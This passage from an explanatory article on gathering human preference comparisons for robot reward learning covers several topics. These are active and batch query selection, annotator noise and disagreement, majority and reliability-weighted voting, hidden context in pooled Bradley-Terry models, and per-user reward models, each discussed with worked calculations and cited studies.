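1. Describe each trajectory by a few numbers, called features. For driving, these were distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading and distance to other vehicles. The trajectory's score is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are what the program has to learn.
2. Draw many guesses at the weights that fit the answers so far. Bıyık and Sadigh drew 1,000.
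3. Take a candidate pair and work out how likely each answer would be under each guess.
4. Calculate how much of the remaining range of guesses each answer would rule out, and keep the smaller of the two amounts.
5. Show the pair for which that smaller amount is largest. Reduce the weight of guesses that fitted the answer badly, then start again from step 2.

The amount that an answer rules out is

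removed(answer) = average over guesses of [1 − P(answer | guess)]

The program scores each pair by the smaller of the amounts its two possible answers would remove, so a high-scoring question should be useful whichever way the annotator answers. Suppose four equally plausible guesses remain. If all four give trajectory A a 95% chance of winning, the answer "A" would remove 0.05 and "B" would remove 0.95, so the pair scores 0.05. If two guesses give A a 90% chance and two give it 10%, either answer would remove 0.5, so the program shows this pair instead.

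With these probabilities, the rule also gives two identical trajectories a score of 0.5, because every guess gives each answer a 50% chance, but the robot would learn nothing from the annotator's choice between them. A better measure is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the right guess were known. The useful pair then scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits and the identical pair scores 1 − 1 = 0. (For speed, Bıyık and Sadigh use a simplified probability that also gives identical trajectories a score of zero.) Favouring pairs that people can tell apart also makes the questions easier for annotators, and *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) aims to improve their experience as well as to use fewer labels.

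*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) uses demonstrations to narrow the range of likely reward functions before the first comparison. In numerical experiments, this was significantly more efficient than a standard active method. The approach is attractive for robot projects that have already paid for demonstrations to train a first policy.

#### Choosing pairs in batches

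Picking questions one at a time can make annotators wait. In Bıyık and Sadigh's five simulated tasks, the computer took between 79 and 189 seconds to prepare each question. If an annotator needs 40 seconds to answer and is paid for waiting, the delay would multiply the cost of each label by between three and almost six. To break even, the selection would have to reduce the number of labels needed by the same factor.

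Bıyık and Sadigh's solution is to choose ten questions at once. Their program samples 500,000 candidate pairs in advance and keeps the 200 whose answers are most uncertain. Taking the top ten would produce near-duplicates, because similar pairs have similar uncertainty. In the best-performing version, called successive elimination, the program finds the two most similar pairs among the 200, discards the less uncertain one, and repeats until ten remain.

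Generating questions in batches cut the average preparation time to between 3.8 and 5.5 seconds per question. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours batches, because the one-at-a-time method had to search for new trajectories instead of drawing on a prepared list. They argue that this method would still be slower with the list. The hardware is from 2018, so the absolute times matter less than the difference.

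Asking questions in batches can require more questions overall, because the answer to one question can't influence the choice of the next in the same batch. On a simple test system with noisy simulated answers, choosing one question at a time took the fewest questions to learn the true weights, batches took more, and random choice took the most. But one-at-a-time selection did poorly on two of the other tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball, possibly because its search settled on mediocre questions.

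Bıyık and Sadigh also prove a loose guarantee. With batches of ten, their method may need about 23 times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove 90% as much of the range of guesses. The proof pessimistically assumes that nine of the ten questions in every batch provide no information.

Their evidence from people is more limited. Ten users answered 150 questions in the driving and ball-tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 were enough to learn to toss the ball. The study had no group answering random questions, so it shows that the method works with people but not how many answers it saves them.

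Batches also suit a large crowd because many annotators can work at the same time. Biyik and Anari (2024) say in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that ordinary active selection loses this advantage. They choose batches with determinantal point processes, which sample sets whose members differ from one another.

#### When random choice does as well

These methods work best when a few features describe everything people care about. A reward model that takes video as input has far too many parameters for the same calculation, so researchers use rougher measures of uncertainty. One is disagreement between reward models, the selection rule that sometimes did worse than random choice for Christiano and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues, citing a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, also describe random choice as competitive with active selection in many environments.

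Yuan and colleagues got a more favourable result in their own test with crowd workers. They collected 100 labels with each of three methods, then trained a policy three times on each set. The disagreement method started with 20 random pairs, then added two rounds of the 40 pairs on which the reward models disagreed most. The entropy method instead picked the pairs whose answers the model was least sure of. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one.

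| Task | Random | Disagreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 42.8 | 63.3 | 44.5 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 47.0 | 64.4 | 62.7 |

The hopping result favors disagreement, which beat random choice by 20 points, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 points. The maze row is harder to trust. Its random and entropy figures, including their standard deviations, match to two decimal places two results that the paper reports elsewhere for its full 2,000-label dataset, one of them from a different training algorithm. The match looks like a copying error. On the hopping task, better selection didn't make up for having fewer labels, since the same training method scored 87 with all 2,000.

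In a crowd, some annotators are less reliable than others. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines active selection with estimates of each annotator's reliability. The crowd was four simulated trainers who gave the right answer 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. After each episode, the program selected the actions it was least certain about, and the trainers labeled each one right or wrong. The program also received the task's ordinary reward.

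In a taxi game, active selection scored 209.75, about the same as random selection's 209.19. It helped more in games with few routes to success, scoring 26.4 to random selection's 19.1 on the most constrained version of a frozen-lake game. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many actions are acceptable, the program's uncertainty about which is best doesn't matter much, so asking about it is no better than asking at random.

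They also tested the method on blood-glucose control for three simulated patients. The table gives the percentage of time that glucose stayed in the target range during training.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Random questions | Active questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Feedback on random questions added 13 to 24 points, and actively choosing the questions added only five to eight more. The experiments didn't involve human annotators, robots or comparisons of trajectories, and the learning algorithm stores a separate value for every situation and action, which isn't feasible for a robot with cameras. The results are a reason to try active selection with real crowds, but they don't show that it works with them.

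In the worked budget, halving the number of labels would save $7,500 (14%) of the $55,000 for a shared preference. For individual preferences, it would save about $42,000 of the $123,000, and 28 hours of each user's time. Active selection therefore seems most worthwhile when every user must supply their own labels. For a shared preference, random pairs are a reasonable default, and researchers could work on reducing robot time instead.

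That calculation assumes that the pairs come from stored trajectories. The 2017 approach of building new trajectories for each question is cheap in simulation, but on a physical robot each new pair would need two rollouts, costing $4 in the example to get a 17-cent label. Bıyık and Sadigh also warn that where safety matters, more research is needed to ensure that the search doesn't try unsafe actions.

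### Labelling trajectories that already exist

Reusing existing rollouts costs less than recording new ones. Yuan and colleagues took most of their trajectories from public datasets, showed annotators a sample of short segments, and then used the reward model to score the entire dataset for policy training. In the worked budget, finding half of the 20,000 rollouts in existing collections would save $20,000. A project could also label its own stored trajectories on new criteria. Adding a hygiene axis to 300 stored toast comparisons, with three labels each, would cost $150, compared with $400 to record 200 new attempts.

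However, stored trajectories only show what earlier policies did. If every recorded attempt slams the plate down, labels can't show how gently a user would like it placed, no matter how many are collected. A dataset of clumsy attempts also won't help much in telling a good attempt from an excellent one.

For the same reason, labels become less useful as a policy improves. A label saying that plated toast is better than dropped toast stays true, but once the robot stops dropping toast, the label no longer helps it choose what to do. Labels also have less effect under the Bradley-Terry loss as the reward model becomes more confident. When the model already gives the preferred attempt a 99% chance of winning, another label in its favour moves the scores only a fiftieth as much as it would at 50%. Meanwhile, the policy may reach situations that nobody has labelled, as it did in Pong.

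One remedy is to keep asking about recent behaviour. Yuan and colleagues' platform can optionally favour trajectories close to the current policy's behaviour, an idea they credit to Hu and colleagues in 2023. Erskine and colleagues describe DUO, a 2025 method by Feng and colleagues that combines this with active selection by choosing pairs that are uncertain, varied and close to what the current policy does.

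Researchers can also update the scores of old trajectories without paying anybody to watch them again. When Yuan and colleagues taught a simulated walker to do continuous front flips, annotators provided labels while the walker trained. After every 50 new labels, the program refitted the reward model and rescored all the stored trajectories. The walker learned the flips from 200 labels. Before the labelling began, it explored for 20,000 steps so that the first comparisons would show varied behaviour.

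A larger study could apply this by, for example, buying 100 comparisons per task in each of three rounds and collecting new rollouts between rounds, instead of buying all 300 at the start. The total cost would be the same, but the robot would have to wait for each round of labels or switch to another task. With three labels per comparison at 40 seconds each, a round of 100 comparisons would take one annotator more than three hours, or ten annotators about 20 minutes.

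## Annotator errors and how to control them

The worked budget allowed three labels per comparison so that researchers could catch errors. But when two annotators disagree about a pair, it doesn't always mean that one of them made an error. One may have clicked on the wrong side, or the two may want different things. In the toast example, one might care most about hygiene and the other about not dropping the food.

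Label noise means labels that don't reflect the annotator's own considered judgement or the criterion that the researchers set. Annotators who judge carefully can still disagree because they want different things. Researchers have good reason to remove noise, but if they remove this disagreement too, the dataset looks cleaner but loses the preferences that a robot with many users has to learn.

### Measuring noise and disagreement separately

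Researchers can measure noise by showing the same person the same pair twice. The person's preferences have probably not changed in between, so a different answer suggests noise. When two people each label a pair once, their answers can differ because of noise, disagreement or both. Researchers need both measurements to estimate how much people disagree.

Suppose each annotator has a considered answer to every pair but gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability e. Two labels from the same person match if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of matching is

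s = (1 − e)² + e²

If 10% of labels are mistakes, s is 0.82, and annotators contradict themselves on 18% of repeated pairs.

Now let d be the share of cases in which two people's considered answers differ. The rate at which their labels match is

b = (1 − d)s + d(1 − s), which gives d = (s − b) / (2s − 1)

If one person's repeated labels match 82% of the time (s = 0.82) and two people's labels match 66% of the time (b = 0.66), then d, the rate at which the two people's considered answers differ, is 0.16/0.64, or 25%. Their labels conflict more often, 34% of the time, because some conflicts come from noise. If s were also 0.66, d would be zero and noise would explain every conflict.

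This estimate depends on the repeat test, which misses any error a person makes both times. One of Lyu and colleagues' participants didn't notice a can bumping the table, and might easily have missed it again. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it. Both problems make noise look smaller than it is and disagreement look larger. A change of mind has the opposite effect. The participant who changed his priorities after seeing the robot recover a fallen can might have given different answers early and late, even if he was careful both times. A longer gap before the repeat makes the first answer harder to remember but gives people more time to change their criteria.

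Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) used repeats to rate their annotators in *RobotEQ 3.0*. Their dataset is about what a robot should do without being asked, for example when it sees a wheelchair user at a crowded tourist attraction. Ten participants looked at images of 1,800 scenes and chose the actions they preferred from five written options for each. They could choose more than one, and chose 2.24 on average. The same test with repeats would also work for choices between trajectories.

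Twenty of the scenes, the same for every participant, appeared a second time without being marked as repeats. This added only about 1% to each person's work. A participant's consistency is the share of their 100 yes-or-no decisions on these scenes (five actions per scene) that stayed the same. For example, someone who picks actions 1 and 3 the first time and actions 1 and 4 the second has kept three of the five decisions, so their consistency for that scene is 0.6.

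Zhang and colleagues don't treat differences between participants as errors. They use consistency only to weight participants when averaging a model's scores, so more consistent people count for more. The weighting is mild, because someone who picked actions at random at the average rate would still repeat about half of their decisions, and so count about half as much as a perfectly consistent person. Subtracting this chance level first would reduce the weight of someone choosing at random to about zero.

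Zhang and colleagues found substantial variation between participants and concluded that preferences are highly individual. Their paper explains how to calculate consistency but doesn't give the ten participants' scores, so readers can't tell how much of the variation is noise. The variation may also be larger than usual, because the researchers chose from a group of twenty the ten people whose questionnaire answers differed most.

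The two measurements also use different scales. Zhang and colleagues compare participants with one another using an F-score, which is twice the number of actions that both people picked, divided by the total number of picks. The two answers in the example above would score 0.5 on this measure and 0.6 on the consistency measure. A study can separate noise from disagreement only if it calculates both measurements the same way.

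### Simulated errors and real ones

Testing a remedy for noise requires knowing the right answers, so researchers often simulate the annotators. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Kimin Lee and colleagues, covers five ways an annotator can depart from perfect answers: random choice, short-sightedness, mistakes, skips and ties.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, simulated crowds of annotators with the first three. Write rₜ(A) for the task's true reward at step t of clip A, and H for the number of steps in the clip. A simulated annotator prefers A with probability

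P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (R(A) − R(B))), where R(A) = Σₜ γ^(H−t) rₜ(A)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings, β and γ. A third setting, ε, adds accidental errors. The table explains these settings and gives examples of skips and ties from studies with real annotators.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | A low β makes answers depend less on the reward | With a gap of 0.8, the annotator picks the better clip 99.97% of the time if β is 10, but 52% if β is 0.1 |
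| Short-sightedness | A γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip | With γ at 0.98, the first of 50 steps counts 37% as much as the last |
| Mistakes | The annotator gives a wrong answer by accident, with probability ε | A slip of the mouse on an obvious pair |
| Skips | The annotator gives no answer | Christiano and colleagues threw out pairs that annotators said they couldn't compare |
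| Ties | The annotator calls the two equal | Yuan and colleagues allowed this in driving tasks if the cars' speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second and no other rule decided |

Skips and ties aren't always errors. "Equal" is the right answer when two attempts are equally good, but it adds noise when annotators use it to avoid a difficult choice.

Chhan and colleagues gave each simulated user random settings, with β between 0.1 and 10, γ between 0.98 and 1, and ε between 0 and 0.2. Most of these users had error rates between 15% and 40%. These rates are plausible because they are close to the 12% to 37% that Brown and colleagues (2019) found among real people.

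The simulation is less realistic about when errors happen. A simulated user is as careful on the last pair as on the first, and never changes criteria. Real people get bored, and one of Lyu and colleagues' participants called the work "incredibly tedious" after 36 pairs, which took people about 15 minutes on average. People also tend to miss the same things, because a slight collision is hard for anyone to see on video. If several annotators share a mistake, more labels won't correct it.

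The simulation also counts every departure from the task's official reward as an error. People sometimes depart from it for good reasons, as they did with Christiano and colleagues' four-legged robot. Yuan and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by another team in which experts' labels often differed from synthetic ones. Some of those differences may come from mistakes in the reward formula rather than in the experts' labels.

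### Training and checking a paid crowd

Yuan and colleagues dealt with errors mainly by preventing them. Their paid workers were aged 18 to 45 and came from many professions, and none had experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the workers rules and explained five example pairs for each task. They also filtered the labels using check items that experts had already labelled. During the work, they reviewed the labels and revised the instructions to address common problems.

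One test of these measures used a simulated car turning left at a junction. Experts labelled 300 clips, then workers labelled clips under three conditions: with only the task description, with the five worked examples added, and with the accuracy filter also added. The workers' agreement with the experts rose with each addition and reached 98%.

The rules behind the 98% figure left workers little room for judgement. They had to prefer a car that reached the finish to one that didn't, and a car that stayed on the road without crashing to one that didn't. If neither rule settled the choice, they had to pick the faster car. The figure therefore shows how well people can apply the researchers' criteria, not what they themselves prefer. Someone who would rather ride in a slower, gentler car still had to pick the faster one. An honest answer would have counted as an error, and enough errors could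 have led the researchers to discard that person's labels.

Check items are useful when a project has one stated criterion. When a project collects people's own preferences, repeated pairs are a better test, because nobody else knows the right answers and repeated pairs compare each person's answers only with their own earlier ones.

The number of check items and the pass mark also matter, although Yuan and colleagues specify neither. A short check catches random clicking much more reliably than mediocre work. Suppose workers answer 20 two-option check items and must get at least 16 right. Someone clicking at random would pass only 0.6% of the time, but a worker who is right 70% of the time would pass 24% of the time. A worker who is right 90% of the time would fail 4% of the time.

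#### Policies trained on the crowd's labels

Yuan and colleagues compared policies trained with three sources of reward: a hand-written formula, a reward model trained on the crowd's labels, and a reward model trained on scripted labels, which always favoured the clip with the higher reward under the formula. The table shows the results with simple neural networks as reward models. IQL and CQL are standard algorithms for training a policy on stored trajectories. Driving results are success rates, and the other tasks use the earlier scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert).

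| Tasks and algorithm | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in mazes, IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Walking, hopping and running, CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| Driving, IQL | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

In the locomotion tasks (walking, hopping and running), IQL policies trained on crowd labels scored eight points lower than those trained on the hand-written reward. Human error probably explains little of this gap, because policies trained on error-free scripted labels scored almost as low. Most of the gap seems to come from replacing a reward at every moment with a model fitted to 2,000 comparisons. The pattern is the same with CQL, but the gap is much larger.

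The result was different for a third algorithm, TD3BC, whose policies averaged 74.8 on the locomotion tasks with scripted labels and 51.9 with crowd labels. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the simple reward model with a transformer, which processes a sequence of moments together, the policies averaged 71.8 with crowd labels and 63.3 with scripted labels. The same human labels can therefore be much worse or somewhat better than error-free ones, depending on the rest of the pipeline.

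The locomotion scores also favour the hand-written reward, because Yuan and colleagues used it to grade the policies. Workers were told to put steady movement ahead of distance, so a policy could follow their labels well and still lose points.

Driving is a fairer test, since success means reaching the goal. The averages are nearly equal, but the results differ widely between tasks. Policies trained on crowd labels had a 70% success rate on the left turn, compared with 53% for the hand-written reward. They did worse on cruising along a straight road (62% compared with 71%) and slightly worse when other cars cut in (80% compared with 85%). In one left-turn run, the policy trained on the hand-written reward hit the vehicle ahead without slowing down, while the crowd-trained policy stopped and waited. The researchers had revised the hand-written reward several times and given it eight components,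 so matching it with comparisons is a good result. But the left turn is also where they tested their quality checks, and the other tasks' labels may have been less accurate.

### Making differences easier to see

Checks can remove a careless worker's labels but don't help a careful one who misses something. Lyu and colleagues' interviews identified three problems that made labelling difficult:

- People found it hard to settle on criteria. Many couldn't tell whether a path was unusually long, for example, because they didn't know how much path lengths varied.
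- They overlooked details, especially if they knew little about robots or the event was hard to see.
- They lost focus. Several wanted to know how well they were doing, and many kept asking how many pairs remained.

Lyu and colleagues then built an interface to address these problems, using 636 simulated trajectories of an arm moving cans. The software groups similar trajectories and first shows pairs from different groups, so annotators see the range of behaviour before they judge finer differences. Buttons under the videos jump to important moments, such as a collision, the pick-up or the can's highest point. Annotators can replay the same moment from both trajectories side by side.

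A chart compares each trajectory with the rest of the dataset on the feature where that trajectory is furthest from average, measured in standard deviations. The software can therefore show people contact force and power use, which the interviewed participants said they would consider.

About every ten pairs, the software repeats an earlier one. If the annotator gives the same answer, the software shows an encouraging message. Otherwise it suggests a break and asks them to stay attentive. This helps with tiredness, but an annotator who changed their mind for a good reason gets the same reminder.

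Lyu and colleagues tested the interface with 42 new participants, who each labelled 105 pairs using either the new interface or a conventional one. The new interface made labels significantly more consistent without significantly increasing mental effort. Its users also found it easier to establish criteria, noticed more relevant details and felt less bored. However, they took significantly longer over each label.

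More consistent labels don't necessarily reflect what people want more accurately. The chart draws attention to one feature of each trajectory, and annotators might give that feature more weight than they otherwise would. If everybody sees the same chart, their answers could become more alike for this reason alone. The study also tested all the changes together against a conventional interface, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the charts, the replay buttons, the order of the pairs or the reminders. A larger project might start with the replay buttons, which show people what happened without suggesting that one quality matters more than the others.

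### Majority voting

If errors remain, researchers can ask several people about the same pair and keep the most common answer. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Three votes give the right answer if all three people are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority of three votes is right 78% of the time, rising to 84% with five votes and 95% with fifteen.

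Majority voting helps much less when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose the deciding event is hard to see in a fifth of the pairs, and annotators label those correctly only 30% of the time. They label the other pairs correctly 80% of the time, so a single label is still 70% accurate overall. A majority vote of three annotators is then only 76% accurate, and a vote of five is 79% accurate. On the difficult pairs, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, so accuracy never gets much above 80% however many people vote.

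Voting also uses labels inefficiently if the project has plenty of pairs. A label that is right 70% of the time provides about 0.12 bits of information about the right answer, so three labels on different pairs provide 0.36 bits. The majority of three votes on one pair provides only 0.25 bits. It may therefore be better to label more pairs once each and use a reward model that allows for errors, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that 10% of answers were random. A project still needs several labels on some pairs to measure how often people differ and identify those whose answers are unusual.

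Majority voting also treats every disagreement between annotators as noise. If 60% of users want speed and 40% want gentleness, a large enough vote will favour speed nearly every time, and the labels will not reflect the other group's preference.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. Chhan and colleagues instead weight annotators by estimated reliability, without using expert answers. They use the Spectral Meta-Learner, a method Fabio Parisi and colleagues published in 2014.

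The method relies on the fact that accurate people tend to agree with one another. Record each label as +1 for A and −1 for B. If errors are independent and A is the right answer half the time, the covariance between the labels of annotators i and j is

covariance = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that annotator i is right. Someone who clicks at random has a p of 0.5, so their covariance with everybody else is zero.

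The program calculates the covariance for every two annotators and arranges the results in a table. It then finds the table's leading eigenvector, which is the set of weights that best captures the overall pattern of agreement. The combined label for a pair is

combined label = sign(Σᵢ vᵢ fᵢ)

where fᵢ is annotator i's label and vᵢ is their weight.

Suppose three annotators are right 90% of the time and four are right 60% of the time. The covariance is 0.64 between two of the accurate annotators, 0.04 between two of the others, and 0.16 between one of each. In the eigenvector, each accurate annotator has about 2.9 times the weight of each of the others. If the three accurate annotators choose A and the other four choose B, B wins the simple vote, but A wins the weighted vote by about 8.6 to 4. With these accuracies, and no other information about the pair, the odds are 144 to 1 that A is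 the right choice.

Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people) and asked them about a walking robot. Weighted votes made fewer errors than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, and fewer than the crowd's best member in nearly all of them. Most improvements over majority voting were no more than four percentage points, with larger ones in crowds whose members varied more in reliability. This makes sense, since weighting votes changes little when everyone is equally reliable.

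Chhan and colleagues then trained policies on three simulated tasks using two crowds of 15, chosen because weighting reduced label errors by about four points in one and made little difference in the other. With the first crowd, policies trained on weighted labels did better on all three tasks, and on two of them came close to policies trained on perfect labels. With the second, weighted and unweighted votes led to more similar policies. Chhan and colleagues suggest that small improvements in the labels add up, because each round of training starts from a better reward model. Since the first crowd was chosen to favour weighting, a typical crowd would probably benefit less.

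#### Careless annotators and minorities

Weights can also reveal disagreement. In another simulation, 11 of 15 users wanted a one-legged robot to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in the robot's training, jumping higher usually meant moving forward less, so the weights separated the two groups, and the minority's weights were mostly below zero. Later, the robot could do both well, and the same trajectories pleased everybody. The two groups then gave the same answers, so the weights no longer separated them.

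With 150 users, 40 of them in a minority group, a standard clustering method identified both groups from the early weights without being given the number of groups. Chhan and colleagues then combined the labels within each group, which preserved the minority preferences that a majority vote would have discarded. Judged against each group's own aim, about 1% of the combined labels were wrong for the minority and none were wrong for the majority.

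These experiments had no human annotators. The method required every user to label every pair, so a crowd of 15 had to provide 15 labels per comparison, five times as many as the worked budget allows. Chhan and colleagues list sparse labels and a study with real people as future work. Real crowds may also break the assumption that errors are independent. If ten people overlook the same collision, the method gives their labels more weight because they agree.

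A weight near zero is also ambiguous, since it could belong to someone who clicks at random or to a careful person whose preferences are mostly unrelated to the majority's. Researchers can tell the two apart by showing annotators some pairs more than once, because the random clicker will contradict about half of their own answers and the careful person will contradict few.

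## When users want different things

Repeated pairs can show that annotators disagree because they want different things. The simplest response is to pool everyone's labels and fit one reward model. When preferences conflict, this can leave users worse off than if the robot had never learned from them.

Suppose 100 people own the same robot, which can carry a cup of tea quickly or slowly. Compared with slow motion, 60 of them gain 1 from fast motion because it saves time. The other 40 lose 5 because it frightens them or spills the tea. The units are arbitrary, but assume that a gain of 1 means the same for everybody. If the robot moves fast for everyone, the average change is

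0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.6 − 2 = −1.4

Suppose 60 of 100 users each gain 1 from fast motion and the other 40 are worse off. If everyone labels carefully, 60% of the labels favour fast motion. The Bradley-Terry model then scores fast motion higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a policy that learns from those scores will move fast for everyone. The scores would be the same whether the 40 lost 0.1 or 500 each, because a label doesn't record how much is at stake. Fast motion lowers the average benefit whenever the 40 lose more than 1.5 each.

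If the robot moved fast for the 60 and slowly for the 40, the average gain would be 0.6 and nobody would lose.

### A vote instead of an average

The problem extends beyond two motions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but the reward model doesn't receive. In the tea example, the hidden context is which of the two groups the annotator belongs to. It could also be the day of the week, or which of two criteria the annotator was applying.

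They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks trajectories by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of A = average over the other trajectories B of P(a random annotator prefers A to B)

The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give every trajectory its own score.

The Borda count is a majority vote when there are only two trajectories, but with more, the ranking also depends on what else is in the dataset. Suppose researchers add a third trajectory, in which the robot moves slowly and takes a pointless detour. Everybody prefers the plain slow motion to the detour. The 60 prefer fast motion to both, and the 40 prefer both to fast motion.

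| Motion | Preferred to fast | Preferred to slow | Preferred to detour | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Slow | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Detour | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Slow motion now ranks first, although 60% of people still prefer fast motion in a direct choice. This helps the other 40%, but only because someone added a bad trajectory to the dataset. So researchers influence whose preferences win when they choose which attempts to record.

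Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 falsely claimed to prefer the detour to the plain slow motion, the Borda count for slow would fall to 40% and fast would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this incentive. Paid annotators who will never use the robot have little reason to misreport, but future owners might.

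Pooling does work under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every trajectory. These conditions reasonably fit people who broadly agree but vary a little, but not the tea example, where people differ much more about fast motion than about slow.

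Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited labels. Fitting a model to numerical scores by least squares would recover the average if the scores measured each person's benefit in the same units. That condition is hard to meet because people use rating scales differently.

#### Detecting hidden context

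Researchers can at least look for signs that people disagree. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each trajectory a range of scores instead of one. One version outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. A large spread indicates that something the model can't see affects how people judge that trajectory.

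Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that visible features account for. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but 0.53 for the two together. The lower combined value revealed the mixture, even though the model received no record of which labels were which.

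A robotics team could use this to find the trajectories that divide people, then ask more questions about them. However, careless labels also widen the spread, so the team would still need to repeat pairs to confirm that people disagree.

### Alternatives to a single pooled model

If researchers record who gave each label, they can try to learn more than one set of preferences. The table compares four approaches by what they assume and what they require from each user. The figures come from simulated tasks and mostly from simulated users.

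| Approach | Main assumption | Labels from each user | Policies to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each user | Each user can give enough labels | About 500 good-or-bad labels to do best in one test | One per user |
| A learned user code | New users resemble those in the training data | 2 to 16 comparisons | One |
| Stated wishes | A fixed list of objectives covers what people care about | One instruction, 25 group comparisons or 500 ordinary comparisons | One |
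| A few groups | Most users are close to one of a few shared preferences | 50 to 100 good-or-bad labels | One per group |

A separate model for each user is the simplest of the four. It needs no assumption about how people resemble each other, and one person's labels can't affect another person's robot. But it learns nothing from other users, so each person has to teach the robot things that everybody would agree on, such as not falling over.

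### A learned code for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user with a short list of numbers, the user code z, which has 8 to 32 numbers in the paper's robot tasks. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers. One network, the encoder, uses a handful of a user's labelled comparisons to estimate the code. A second network, the reward model, takes the code as an extra input.

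The two networks train together. For each user, the encoder turns one set of labels into a range of plausible codes, and the program draws a code from that range. The loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred, z) − r(other, z)) + β × KL(q(z | labels) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with the user code added. In the second, q is the encoder's estimate for this user, p is the general distribution of codes, and KL measures how far apart they are. The second term discourages the encoder from giving each user an extreme code of their own, and β controls how strongly.

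The policy also takes the code as an input and trains with many different codes. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates their code and the policy uses it, without retraining either network.

Poddar and colleagues found that the arbitrary scale of reward scores becomes a practical problem with user codes. One user's scores might span 2 points and another's 200, and a policy trained on both will mostly learn to satisfy the second user. They therefore replaced each situation's raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other situations sampled from the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1, and is again the Borda count, but for one user's preferences instead of a whole crowd's.

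The experiments covered four simulated tasks: steering to a preferred place in a maze, putting a box in one of two places, putting a bowl in one of five places in a home, and tidying a kitchen by material or by function. On all four, policies with user codes succeeded more often than policies from pooled reward models. In the maze, the pooled model averaged users' goals and the policy went to the wrong place. With 100 users who ranked the five bowl locations differently, the method also did significantly better than pooled models.

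#### How few labels a new user needs

Each new user answered between 2 and 16 comparison questions. Some questions reveal nothing about a user because everyone gives the same answer, so Poddar and colleagues also used active selection to choose the set of questions that would reveal the most about the code. They report in the main text that this achieved the same performance with half the questions. In the appendix they report a larger reduction, with about two chosen questions doing as well as about eight random ones. Every new user can answer the same questions, so the program has to find the best ones only once.

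The number can be low because other people have already given many more labels. Training used 5,000 sets of labelled comparisons for the maze task and 10,000 for the box task. Even at two comparisons per set, that is 10,000 and 20,000 labels. A project can spread that work over many people, as long as each gives several labels.

The code can also only represent the kinds of differences that appeared in training. If no training user minded noise, a new user who minds it would get the code of somebody who doesn't.

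More varied users may also be harder to tell apart. In a separate test on chatbot answers with two types of user, a pooled model was right about 50% of the time on comparisons where the types disagreed, and the method with user codes was right 75% of the time. With four types, the figures were 53% and 61%. The four-type test was harder partly because some questions couldn't distinguish particular types.

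In those chatbot tests, the method still beat pooled models when Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of a new user's answers. Allowing for disagreement also did not hurt performance when all users shared one preference. The method scored 77.2% in that case, compared with 77.0% for an ordinary reward model.

All the users were simulated by scripts. Poddar and colleagues made their own because no large, realistic dataset of different people's preferences existed. For the robot tasks, their scripts compared single moments, such as two positions in the maze, which is much simpler than comparing two attempts at folding a shirt.

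### A policy that takes instructions

Some people can simply say what they want. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, trained one policy to search simulated homes for an object while balancing five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects and staying safe. The total reward is a weighted sum,

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅

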